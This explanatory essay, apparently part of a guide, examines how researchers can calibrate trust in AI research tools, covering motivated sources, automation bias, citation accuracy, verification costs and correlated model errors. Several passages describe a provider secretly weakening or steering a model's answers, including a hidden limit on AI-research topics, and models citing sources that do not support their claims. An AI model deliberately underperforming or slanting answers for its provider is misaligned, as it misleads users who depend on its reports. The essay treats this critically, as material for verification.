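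None of this amounts to loyalty to the maker. To test for loyalty, researchers can ask a model to score the same text several times, changing only the name of its supposed author. If the score rises when the text is attributed to the provider's own model, the attribution must be the cause. Some recent system cards include self-preference tests, which are useful, although the company is testing its own product for bias in the company's favour. A researcher who uses a model as a judge can run a small version of the test on a few dozen texts, first with all names removed and then with the names swapped.

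### Do models discount motivated sources?

A model with no bias of its own can still draw on texts written by people with something to sell. A researcher who asks for a summary of the evidence on a laboratory instrument may get an answer based on the manufacturer's brochures, reviews by paid consultants and independent tests. She needs the model to give less weight to the sources that profit from her purchase. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*

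They compared the models with a mathematical account of how a careful listener treats advice. In this account, a speaker considers

λ × the listener's gain + (1 − λ) × the speaker's own gain

where λ runs from 0 for a completely selfish speaker to 1 for a completely generous one. Suppose a bad product would cost the listener 5 points and earn the speaker a commission of 10. A friend with a λ of 0.8 gets 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 10 = −2, and doesn't recommend it. A stranger with a λ of 0.2 gets 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 10 = 7, and does. A recommendation from the friend is therefore good evidence that the product isn't bad, while one from the stranger is worth very little.

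The models followed this reasoning well in short invented cases about finance, property and medicine. Wu and colleagues varied how close the speaker was to the listener and how much he earned from the recommendation. The correlation between the models' judgements and the account's predictions was 0.91 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Models that reason at length before answering did worse, with 0.71 for o1 and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

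The results were much worse with real advertising. The researchers took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names and asked three models to rate the product, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel gained from the deal. All the correlations were below 0.2, and some were about zero. A model might rate a channel as untrustworthy and well paid, and then rate the product as if neither mattered. The problem was worse with longer segments, which suggests that the models lost track of the speaker's motives among the other details.

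This test measures the consistency of a model's ratings, not the quality of the products, and the three models were old by 2026. But the material a research tool reads is more like the videos than the short cases, because brochures and papers are long and the funder is often named only in a footnote. A tool that can explain, when asked, why a company's claims should be discounted may still fail to discount them.

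Wu and colleagues also added a sentence asking the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product and to pay attention to the channel's intentions and incentives. This raised the correlation in every case, once from about zero to 0.31, but it stayed far below its level in the short cases. A researcher can add a similar sentence, or ask the tool to list who funded each source before summarising them. An advantage of the list is that she can check it against the papers and decide for herself how much weight the manufacturer's own study deserves.

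## How do people decide how far to rely on an automated system?

The experiments on sponsored answers show how a company can influence a model's output, but a slanted answer does little harm until somebody acts on it. Engineers and psychologists have spent decades studying what leads people to act on a machine's output, mostly with pilots, ship crews and plant operators. Their work helps explain why a researcher may depend too heavily on an AI model, and why a long run of good answers is weak evidence about its provider's motives.

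### Misuse and disuse

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) defines misuse as relying on automation too much, so that people stop monitoring it or let it bias their decisions, and disuse as neglecting automation that could have helped. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground, because its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

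False alarms are a common cause of disuse. According to Parasuraman and Riley, designers often fail to consider how rare a problem is when they decide how sensitive an alarm should be. Suppose a program checks 1,000 references, of which 10 are fabricated. It catches 9 of the 10 but also flags 5% of the 990 genuine references, or about 50. Only 9 of its about 59 warnings are correct, so a busy researcher may start to ignore them.

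Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without considering how this will affect the people who work with the system. An example would be a head of department who makes staff screen papers with an AI model but gives them no time to check its choices. Abuse can lead to misuse, because the staff have little choice but to accept the model's output.

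### Why people stop checking

Complacency is poor monitoring of a system that usually works. Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's advice replace one's own search for information. In a short review of the field, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) defines two kinds of error that this bias produces. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem the machine did not flag, and an error of commission when they follow its incorrect advice.

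Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people rely on an automated aid in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them the aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). The aid monitored the instruments, announced events and recommended actions. The students knew that it was very reliable but not perfect, and that the instruments were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the instruments. When it recommended a wrong action, they followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

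These figures cover only the events where the aid failed, so they don't show that the students would have been better off without it overall. But they suggest a tool's omissions are especially hard to catch. A researcher gets no warning when a literature tool leaves out a study, and having the tool makes her less likely to look for it herself.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and found complacency in both novices and experts, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. In studies that Lee and See describe, people whose only task was to monitor a system noticed almost all its failures, whereas people with several tasks missed many, and experienced pilots did no better.

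A trusting nature does not fully explain complacency. In one of these studies, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4% of the failures, compared with 18.7% for the low scorers. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may be better at adjusting their trust to the system's performance. They also report an experiment in which people became much better at spotting the automation's failures after doing the monitoring task themselves for ten minutes. A researcher who screens papers with an AI model could similarly screen a batch by hand every week or so.

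Checking less can also be sensible. If a check takes ten minutes, and 1% of unchecked answers contain an error that wastes five hours, skipping the check saves ten minutes and loses an average of three. But this calculation depends on knowing the error rate, and a researcher who has stopped checking has no good way to learn that it has risen.

### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. If a model's bug fixes are right 80% of the time, a researcher who believes they are right 95% of the time trusts it too much, and one who believes only half are right trusts it too little. Lee and See link too much trust to misuse and too little to disuse.

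Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of ability. Carson and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison that found errors in 30% to 90% of chatbots' citations to scientific papers, depending on the chatbot. A researcher who was moderately wary of every chatbot would have had poor resolution, because she would have trusted a system that got three citations in ten wrong about as much as one that got nine in ten wrong.

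Specificity is the degree to which a person's trust is limited to a particular part of a system or a particular time. A researcher whose trust has high functional specificity might trust a model's Python code but not its reference lists. If her trust also had high temporal specificity, she would reconsider it after the provider updated the model, or when she saw a notice that a fallback had written the answer.

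Under good conditions, people can judge the parts of an automated system separately. Lee and See report that in simulated factories, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Those operators could see which controller had failed. A researcher using an AI tool sees one text box, but the model, search service, filters and hidden instructions all contribute to the answer, so she may not know which of them to distrust.

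### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See argue that people base their trust in automation on three kinds of information. Performance is what the system does and how reliably it does it. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the task. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the person is using it as the designers intended. For a literature tool, performance would include how many relevant papers it finds, and process would include which databases it searches and how it ranks results. Purpose would include whether the provider designed it only to find the best evidence or also to promote a partner's journals.

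Lee and See's scheme builds on Mayer and colleagues' three grounds for trust (ability, integrity and benevolence) but replaces benevolence with purpose. Software has no goodwill towards its user, but Lee and See argue that it embodies its designers' intentions. Judging its purpose therefore includes asking whether its designers have a motive to mislead.

Early research studied factories and cockpits, where designers and operators mostly wanted the same thing. For example, the person who builds a controller for a pasteurisation plant and the person who runs it both want safe milk. Lee and See could therefore reasonably expect that operators who learned the designer's intent would trust the automation to achieve it. A company that sells AI models has several aims, and a researcher may know that the company built a tool to find papers without knowing what else it wants the tool to do.

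People often judge a system's purpose before they have seen it perform. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, operators read a description of what the automation was for and began with high trust in its purpose. The provider usually writes the description of a research tool, so a new user's trust may rest largely on marketing. Later, she can observe how dependable and predictable the tool is.

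Users can try to infer a provider's purpose from how well its system works, but performance is weak evidence of purpose. In a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, people ran a simulated pasteurisation system and separately rated their trust in its performance, process and purpose. Changes in how well the system worked explained more of the variation in the performance ratings than in the other two. This makes sense, because people can learn little about what a designer wanted from a pump that delivers the wrong amount of liquid. Similarly, users can tell from a model's excellent Python that its provider can train a model to program well, but that would be true whether or not the provider also favoured its own cloud service.

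### What 200 good answers prove

Suppose a researcher has checked 200 of a model's answers and found no mistakes. If the model fails on each request with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 200 good answers in a row is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.49%. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three approximates this figure by dividing 3 by the number of faultless trials, which gives 1.5% here. She can therefore take 1.5% as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because at any higher rate the chance of finding no mistakes would have been less than 5%.

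That is good evidence about performance, but only for requests like those 200. If the provider weakens the model's answers on a topic that none of the 200 requests covered, her record won't show it.

The bound can be correct even if every answer on one topic is bad. Suppose the 200 requests are a random sample of her work, and 1% of her work concerns the restricted topic. There is a 13% chance that none of the 200 concern it (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). The model's overall failure rate is about 1%, which is within the bound, but it fails every time she asks about that topic.

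Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the provider has a hidden limit on the topic. Two hundred good answers about other subjects are equally likely with or without the limit, so her estimate should stay at 10%. She would learn much more from ten answers on the topic itself. If the limit spoiled half of such answers, all ten would be good only about once in a thousand times. If an unrestricted model would get them all right, ten good answers should lower her estimate to about 0.01%.

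This works only if she suspects the right topic and can recognise a spoiled answer. Steering is harder to count than an outright mistake, because if a model recommends a decent but overpriced instrument, she may record the answer as a success. The provider may also change the system, and her 200 answers would then describe only the old version.

Experience can still provide some evidence of purpose when it includes cases where helping the user went against the provider's interests. If a model repeatedly recommends a competitor's product when that product is better, the researcher has seen it put her interests ahead of its provider's commercial ones. A hundred correct answers about Latin grammar provide no such evidence, because the provider had nothing to gain from wrong answers.

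People also tolerate known limits better than unpredictable ones. In experiments that Lee and See reviewed, a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large, constant error did. People also continued to rely on faulty automation if they knew about the fault in advance. A researcher who knows that her model answers questions about virus genetics poorly can ask those questions elsewhere and keep using the model for statistics.

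### Do experts rely on language models well?

Some of the most careful studies of expert reliance on language models involve physicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In 2024 Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In their 2025 trial on patient management, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. Everett and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI help improved physicians' diagnoses whether they saw the model's opinion before or after forming their own. Physicians working with the model did not clearly outperform the model alone in any of the three trials.

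One explanation is disuse, in which physicians reject good advice and so lower the pair's score. But average scores can't show how often physicians rejected good advice and how often they followed bad advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered alone and then saw the answer from CORA, a tool that searches textbooks and guidelines and shows the passages it relied on. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

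Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The results depended strongly on whether the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

| What happened | A passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right, and a physician who had been wrong adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
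| CORA was wrong, and a physician who had been right kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When advice appeared to be supported, the physicians therefore made better use of it if it was good, but were much less able to resist it if it was bad. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct, and the physicians did not reliably notice the difference. A researcher faces the same problem when a model cites a real paper on her subject that does not support the model's claim.

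The finding about bad advice rests on only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so they can't show that the citations caused the physicians to follow the bad advice. The physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found it convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it. No comparison group reconsidered the question without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

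Other research makes a causal effect plausible. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which citations increased people's stated trust in a model's answers even when the researchers picked the citations at random. In another study, flawed suggestions from a language model made physicians less accurate even though they had been trained in AI. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase overreliance, but can reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

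Asking people to decide before they see a machine's advice also reduces overreliance, according to the same review. It doesn't eliminate it. The physicians in the CORA study recorded their own answers first, and 15 of 23 still abandoned a correct one when a passage seemed to support CORA's mistake. But a researcher who writes down her diagnosis of a failed training run before asking a model will at least notice when she changes her mind, and can ask what evidence changed it.

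People's satisfaction with an answer is a poor guide to whether they should have relied on it. Anthropic analysed conversations that Claude users had rated and found that users gave more favourable ratings than usual when Claude might have distorted their beliefs, values or actions. Ratings were less favourable than usual when users seemed to have acted against their own values or judgement, but users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated the conversations favourably. These findings may not apply to experts, because few of the conversations concerned science or programming and people choose which conversations to rate. The pattern is consistent with the idea that people can correct their trust only after they find out that something went wrong.

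None of these physician trials varied what participants knew about the provider's motives. Chanda and colleagues hid the titles of the textbooks and guidelines so that the physicians would judge the passages by their content. The book experiment by Salvi and colleagues comes closer, because some readers saw a warning about sponsorship, but those readers were not experts judging a question in their own field.

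To test how experts respond to a provider's interests, researchers could show physicians the same answers and citations from an AI research tool, and tell a random half that a drug manufacturer built it. Well-calibrated physicians would become more cautious about the tool's answers on that manufacturer's drugs, but not on unrelated diagnoses. If they became equally suspicious of all its answers, the disclosure would replace some over-reliance with under-reliance.

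### Can an apology restore trust?

A researcher may also have to decide whether to rely on a provider again after it has let her down. Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, tested how people respond to apologies and denials. Participants watched a video of a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client. Depending on the version, the accusation was that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough or that she had broken them on purpose to please the client. The accountant either apologised or denied responsibility.

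An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation concerned competence, but a denial restored more when it concerned integrity. The usual explanation is that people know a competent accountant can make a mistake, so an apology with a promise to learn reassures them, whereas they assume that only a dishonest accountant would cheat, so an apology mainly confirms that she did it. When evidence of guilt emerged later, however, people trusted the accountant more if she had apologised than if she had denied it.

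People can see the same mistake by a company as a failure of judgement or of honesty. Anthropic called its hidden limit on AI research a wrong tradeoff, which presents it as a failure of judgement. A customer who accepts that description may find the apology reassuring, while one who sees a willingness to mislead users may regard it as an admission. The experiment can't show which customer is right, and it concerned only one job applicant, a stranger, in one interview. A company consists of many people and, unlike an applicant, can replace managers or change its procedures.

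A software fix proves less when the failure was one of integrity rather than competence. If a bug caused the bad answers, the provider can fix it, and users can check the fix by repeating the requests that failed. If the provider chose to weaken the answers, a successful repeat shows only that it has stopped doing so on those requests. New rules may not restore trust either. Lee and See cite research on organisations which found that formal rules and legalistic remedies failed to restore trust after someone had violated shared values, and could even reduce it further.

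Trust in a machine can also stay low after the machine has improved. When operators in the pasteurisation experiments took over a pump by hand, they could no longer see how its automatic controller would have performed, and Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust did not fully recover. A researcher who has moved all her work to another provider likewise no longer sees answers from the old provider. She could check whether it has improved, without depending on its answers, by occasionally sending it a question she has already answered herself.

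## Can a researcher check the output instead of trusting the provider?

A researcher who already knows the answer can check a model's reply at a glance. Most checks take longer, and the longer they take, the more she has to trust the provider. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 is slow by hand. But if a model proposes 89 and 97, she can multiply them in seconds and be sure of the result even if the provider is dishonest.

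In verifiable computation, computer scientists apply the same principle to large calculations. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) describes how a weak computer passes the work to a powerful but untrusted one and receives a short proof of correctness that takes little computation to check. Research tasks are rarely this easy to check. Some take almost as much effort to check as to do, according to *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), and others take more. A programmer may write code quickly, for example, but need a full security audit to show that it has no vulnerabilities.

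Suppose a task would take the researcher P hours to do herself, checking the model's output takes C hours, and the output fails the check with probability q, in which case she has to do the task herself. Using the model then takes C + qP hours on average, so it saves time only if C is less than (1 − q)P. If P is five hours and q is 20%, the limit is four hours. A script that she can test in one hour takes her two hours on average (1 + 0.2 × 5). An analysis that takes four and a half hours to check takes her five and a half on average, so doing it herself is faster.

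A researcher may be tempted to skip the check. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that AI has made plausible papers and surveys easy to produce but not comparably easy to check. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, note that a novice may need days to assess a claim that an expert can assess in minutes.

Machine-checked proofs are the easiest research outputs to verify. Code with independent tests comes next, followed by calculations, citations, literature summaries, judgements of importance and the choice of a research direction. Even with the best check, a researcher must still trust the provider on anything the check doesn't test.

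### Proofs, code and calculations

For a machine-checked proof, someone writes every step in a formal language such as Lean, and a program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. This shows that the formal statement is true, given the usual axioms, regardless of who wrote the proof or why. It doesn't show that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, an AI system called Aristotle solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős, number 124 in an online collection, with a trivial proof. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), the formal version was weaker than the problem Erdős intended, and nobody noticed until the proof appeared.

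Such mistakes are common even when people write the statements carefully. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers wrote and reviewed formal versions of 50 theorems, and AI audits then found mistakes in 11. Another collection, of 3,604 formal statements, had 511 accepted corrections of this kind by October 2026. AI audits can also miss such mistakes. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a model's own review missed three wrong statements through several rounds, until a person constructed counterexamples.

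A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it is supposed to confirm. In 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time, and published a formal version in Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two. In one step, the written proof bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using derivatives of another function up to order m + 4. The Lean version needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it proves a weaker bound.

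A mathematician who borrows the stronger intermediate result can't rely on the Lean check, although Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code supports the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They also gave a model a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, based on the incorrect factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned a valid Lean proof, but it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so it did not confirm the original argument.

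Tests show that a program gives the expected results for the inputs tested. They don't catch bad design choices, as with the pixel-art model whose developer blamed Claude even though all the tests had passed. Suppose a model writes a script to analyse a drug trial, and the script drops every patient with missing measurements. The script may pass all its tests, but if the sickest patients missed their appointments, the drug will look better than it is. If the same model writes the tests, they may be based on the same assumptions. The researcher can write her own tests before she sees the code, or run the script on simulated data to which she has added an effect of known size.

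Recomputing a calculation in different software shows that the number follows from the inputs and the formula, but not that the formula was appropriate. If a model treats 120 measurements from 12 mice as if they came from 120 different mice, a second program will reproduce the same misleadingly small p-value. Recognising the mistake takes statistical training. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) concludes that checking whether an analysis suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing the analysis, so the researchers who most need the model's help are the least able to check its work.

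### How often do sources support the claims?

A researcher can check that a cited source exists, that it is relevant and that it supports the claim, though each check takes longer than the one before. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured all three for 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports. For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant. The share of pages that supported the claim was lower, ranging from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

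Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make.

| Maximum tool calls | Claims supported, GPT-5.4 | Claims supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

A long search therefore isn't evidence of careful citation. The links kept working and the sources stayed on topic throughout, so someone who only clicked on the sources wouldn't have noticed any decline.

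These figures may overstate the problem. An AI judge graded the claims after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions. When the judge was uncertain about a claim, it counted the claim as unsupported. The researchers' software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, although a writer may mean the citation to support only the last sentence.

Other studies give very different figures. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that 40% to 68% of citations were accurate in three AI search engines. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), three models answered unsolved biomedical questions and gave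 4,649 citations to real sources. About 37% fully supported the claim, 47% partly supported it and 16% did not support it. A second AI judge put the unsupported share at 11%.

The studies used different questions, models and standards, and providers have since released newer models, so a researcher can't apply any study's error rate to her own tool. In all of the studies, though, cited sources that existed and were on the right subject often failed to support the claim.

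People misquote sources too. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations and references in the medical literature. They estimated that 16.9% were wrong and 8.0% seriously wrong, and found no improvement over the years. So a misstated source is not by itself a sign that a provider has interfered.

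A researcher may not be able to tell from an answer's appearance which citations to check. Forum AI, a start-up that tested four chatbots on news questions, said the most professional-looking answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so the finding needs confirmation, but it is a reason to check citations at random.

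### Ten citations out of sixty

Suppose a model writes a review with 60 citations, 3 of which misstate their source, and the researcher checks 10 at random. She misses every error only if all 10 come from the 57 accurate citations. The probability of that is

57/60 × 56/59 × … × 48/51 = (50 × 49 × 48) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.573

so she finds at least one error with a probability of 1 − 0.573, or about 43%. If each check takes ten minutes, greater certainty soon becomes expensive.

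| Citations checked | Time | Chance of finding at least one of the 3 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 43% |
| 20 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 71% |
| 30 | 5 hours | 88% |
| 38 | 6 hours 20 minutes | 95% |
| 60 | 10 hours | 100% |

A small sample is much better at exposing a bad tool. If 24 of the 60 citations were wrong, which is within the range of error rates that Onweller and colleagues measured, a researcher who checked 10 at random would find at least one error more than 99% of the time.

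Deliberate bias is harder to catch because a provider can concentrate it where people seldom look. Suppose 20 of the 60 sources are behind a paywall, and the researcher picks her 10 from the other 40. Her chance of finding at least one of the three errors is still 43% if they fell at random, but zero if all three concern paywalled papers. A provider could exploit this without knowing her habits if it knew that most users behave in a similar way. The same pattern can arise by accident, because users report the errors they find, the provider corrects those, and the rest remain.

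Biased errors also do more damage than the same number of random ones. Three random mistakes will probably affect three unrelated points, but three that all exaggerate the accuracy of one company's instrument could decide a purchase. The researcher should therefore check the citations that touch on the provider's interests as well as a random sample. If six of the 60 citations concern products that the provider or its advertisers sell, she can read all six sources in an hour and find any misstatement among them.

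### What a summary leaves out

A review may cite 60 papers accurately but omit the ten that contradict it. Checking a sample of the citations won't reveal the omission. To find the missing papers, the researcher has to search the literature herself, which is much of the work she wanted to avoid.

In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) measured how many articles AI tools missed on a topic whose literature they already knew. Schultz had led a published review of 102 articles on the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. The researchers asked five AI tools to find every peer-reviewed article that contained the phrase. The best tool found 42, the worst found 7, and all five together found 57. Gemini Deep Research reported 35 articles but named only 16, so nobody could check the other 19.

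Much of the problem was lack of access to articles. With a university library login, OpenAI's Codex found 82 articles instead of 42, and Anthropic's Claude Code found 79 instead of 15. The American Meteorological Society's website blocked automated requests from Claude Code but not from Codex, so the choice of provider affected which journals a researcher could search. None of this suggests that a provider wanted to hide weather research. But the finished summary would look the same if the omissions were deliberate, and a provider accused of bias could plausibly blame a paywall.

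AI tools may also present a skewed selection of what they find. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that they are more likely to cite popular sources and don't cite some of the search results that support their claims. *DeepTRACE* found that 55% to 95% of deep-research answers were one-sided, depending on the tool.

A researcher can estimate how much a tool has missed without repeating the whole search. She can list ten papers that any good review should include and see how many the tool found. She can also compare the tool's results with a short search of her own, using a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the tool finds 40 relevant papers, her search finds 30, and 20 appear in both. The tool found two-thirds of the papers in her search. If it also found two-thirds of all relevant papers, there are about 60, and the two searches together have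 missed about ten.

This estimate assumes that the two searches miss papers independently. If both miss the same paywalled journals, the estimate will be too low. She should therefore search differently from the tool, for example by following the references in a few central papers, and look especially for findings the provider would not welcome.

### Importance and research direction

Al Kalbani and colleagues also gave three tools all 102 articles and asked how central the Spanish plume was to each. The tools recognised all 18 articles that dealt with it substantially, but also classed between 40% and 79% of the 84 passing mentions as substantial. Two experts read the tools' summaries without knowing which tool wrote which, and found them largely accurate but not very insightful.

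The researchers could count these mistakes because they had the earlier review's classifications. Usually there are no such classifications to check against. A second expert's opinion can show whether specialists agree that a paper matters, but specialists may follow the same fashion or share a blind spot. Ma observes that reviewers can often form a first view of novelty and significance from an abstract, but must trace the whole argument to judge whether its claims are valid. An opinion about importance is therefore easy to form but hard to prove wrong, which leaves a provider room to favour certain work.

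The choice of a research direction is the hardest output to check. The researcher may not learn for years whether it was good, and she never sees the results of the projects she rejected. Accurate evidence doesn't guarantee a good recommendation. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes a test in which the systems cited correct evidence but wrongly forecast where research would go. A provider that sells computing time would gain if its model favoured projects that need a lot of it, and every fact in the proposal could still be true.

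### The time checking takes

*How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites an earlier study in which programmers spent 22.4% of their sessions thinking about and checking an AI assistant's suggestions. This work can use up the time the tool saves. In a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), developers took about 20% longer when they could use AI. The tools have since improved a great deal, so the trial is a poor guide to how long the same work would take now.

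The more recent *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) estimates that reproducing published computing experiments took four to six times less effort with AI, including the time spent reviewing code and fixing errors. But the researchers compared their hours with their own recollections of similar work, which they acknowledge could exaggerate the saving.

AI drafts of scientific assessments still need a lot of human work. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), 13 authors spent about 46.5 hours writing and editing a climate report with an AI system. The report went through 104 versions, and its references rose from 26 in an AI-generated draft to 67 in the final one.

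Better records make checking easier. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) reports that an audit with a fixed budget could not verify 42% to 59% of the claim records from several AI research systems, compared with 7% for XCIENTIST, the system the paper presents. The audit was largely automated, and people who reviewed 20 of its labels kept only 14. A researcher using an ordinary AI tool can ask for the exact passage and page number behind each claim to find the evidence quickly, but she still has to open the source because the model may invent the passage.

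Slow checking creates economic pressure to skip it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that companies will deploy more unverified work as the cost of automation falls faster than the cost of verification. Researchers have deadlines too, and automation bias makes it easier to accept an answer without checking it. Still, eight of the 15 researchers in the study that Help Net Security described repeatedly checked names, dates and citations by hand.

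### Asking a second model

A researcher can also send her question to a model from another provider. She should phrase it neutrally, asking "What could explain these training logs?" rather than "Is the learning rate too high?", and leave out the first model's answer. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's report on its own AI system, warns that a checking model easily adopts the first model's assumptions if it sees that model's full reasoning.

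A guide in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, adds that she should not tell the model which answer she prefers and should use a conversation without stored memories, because a model may tailor its answer to information it has about her. When she compares the two answers, she can have a colleague remove the models' names so that her opinion of either company doesn't influence her. A third model could make the comparison instead, but it may favour text like its own even without the names.

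Checking one model's answer against another's is less useful if both make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random guessing among the three wrong options. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even for models from different companies.

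Suppose two models each get 20% of four-option questions wrong. If their errors were independent and they chose among the wrong options at random, both would be right on 64% of questions and they would agree on a wrong answer on about 1.3%, so about 2% of the agreed answers would be wrong. Now suppose that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time, as in Kim and colleagues' data. Both would be right on 70% of questions and they would agree on a wrong answer on 6%, so about 8% of the agreed answers would be wrong.

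Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Disagreement between models is therefore useful for finding questions that need a closer look, but a vote is a poor way to answer them.

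High agreement doesn't prove that models learned the same errors from the same data. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cautions that agreement also depends on how tempting a particular wrong answer is, and that even independent models will give the same wrong answer if it is tempting enough. But the cause makes little difference to a researcher deciding whether to believe two models that agree.

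Asking the same model again is an even weaker check. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed tests in which students put each question to a model 50 times. On difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 was an old model by 2026, but the result shows that a model can be consistent because it repeats the same mistake.

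Checking output with a second provider's model is more useful for catching bias that serves the first provider's commercial interests than for catching errors both models share. OpenAI's and Google's models may share a misconception about statistics, but Google has no reason to recommend a service just because OpenAI sells it. But the second provider may have its own interest. It would gain customers if its model criticised a competitor's work, as Gemini did when Keeper's chief executive asked it to look for sabotage by Claude. Two providers can also share an interest, for example in selling more AI or attracting the same advertisers. Running an open-weight model on the researcher's own computer avoids instructions added by a provider hosting the model, but training may still have biased it.

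Models are also unreliable judges of evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites a test in which AI judges scored below 55% accuracy and did worst at verifying evidence. So the researcher should use the second model to help decide what to check, then go to the source, the data or a person who knows the subject. *Apodex 1.1* reports that giving the checker one specific claim and its evidence worked better than having it solve the whole problem again, and she can use the second model the same way.

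### How much to check

A check is worth making if

probability of an error × cost of the error × chance that the check finds it > cost of the check

where both costs are in hours. Suppose a citation has a 5% chance of being wrong, a mistake would cost the researcher 20 hours, and a ten-minute check would catch it 90% of the time. The check saves 0.05 × 20 × 0.9 = 0.9 hours, or 54 minutes, on average. If a mistake would cost little, she can skip the check. She will have to guess the numbers, and harm to other people, such as patients, should count for far more than her own lost hours.

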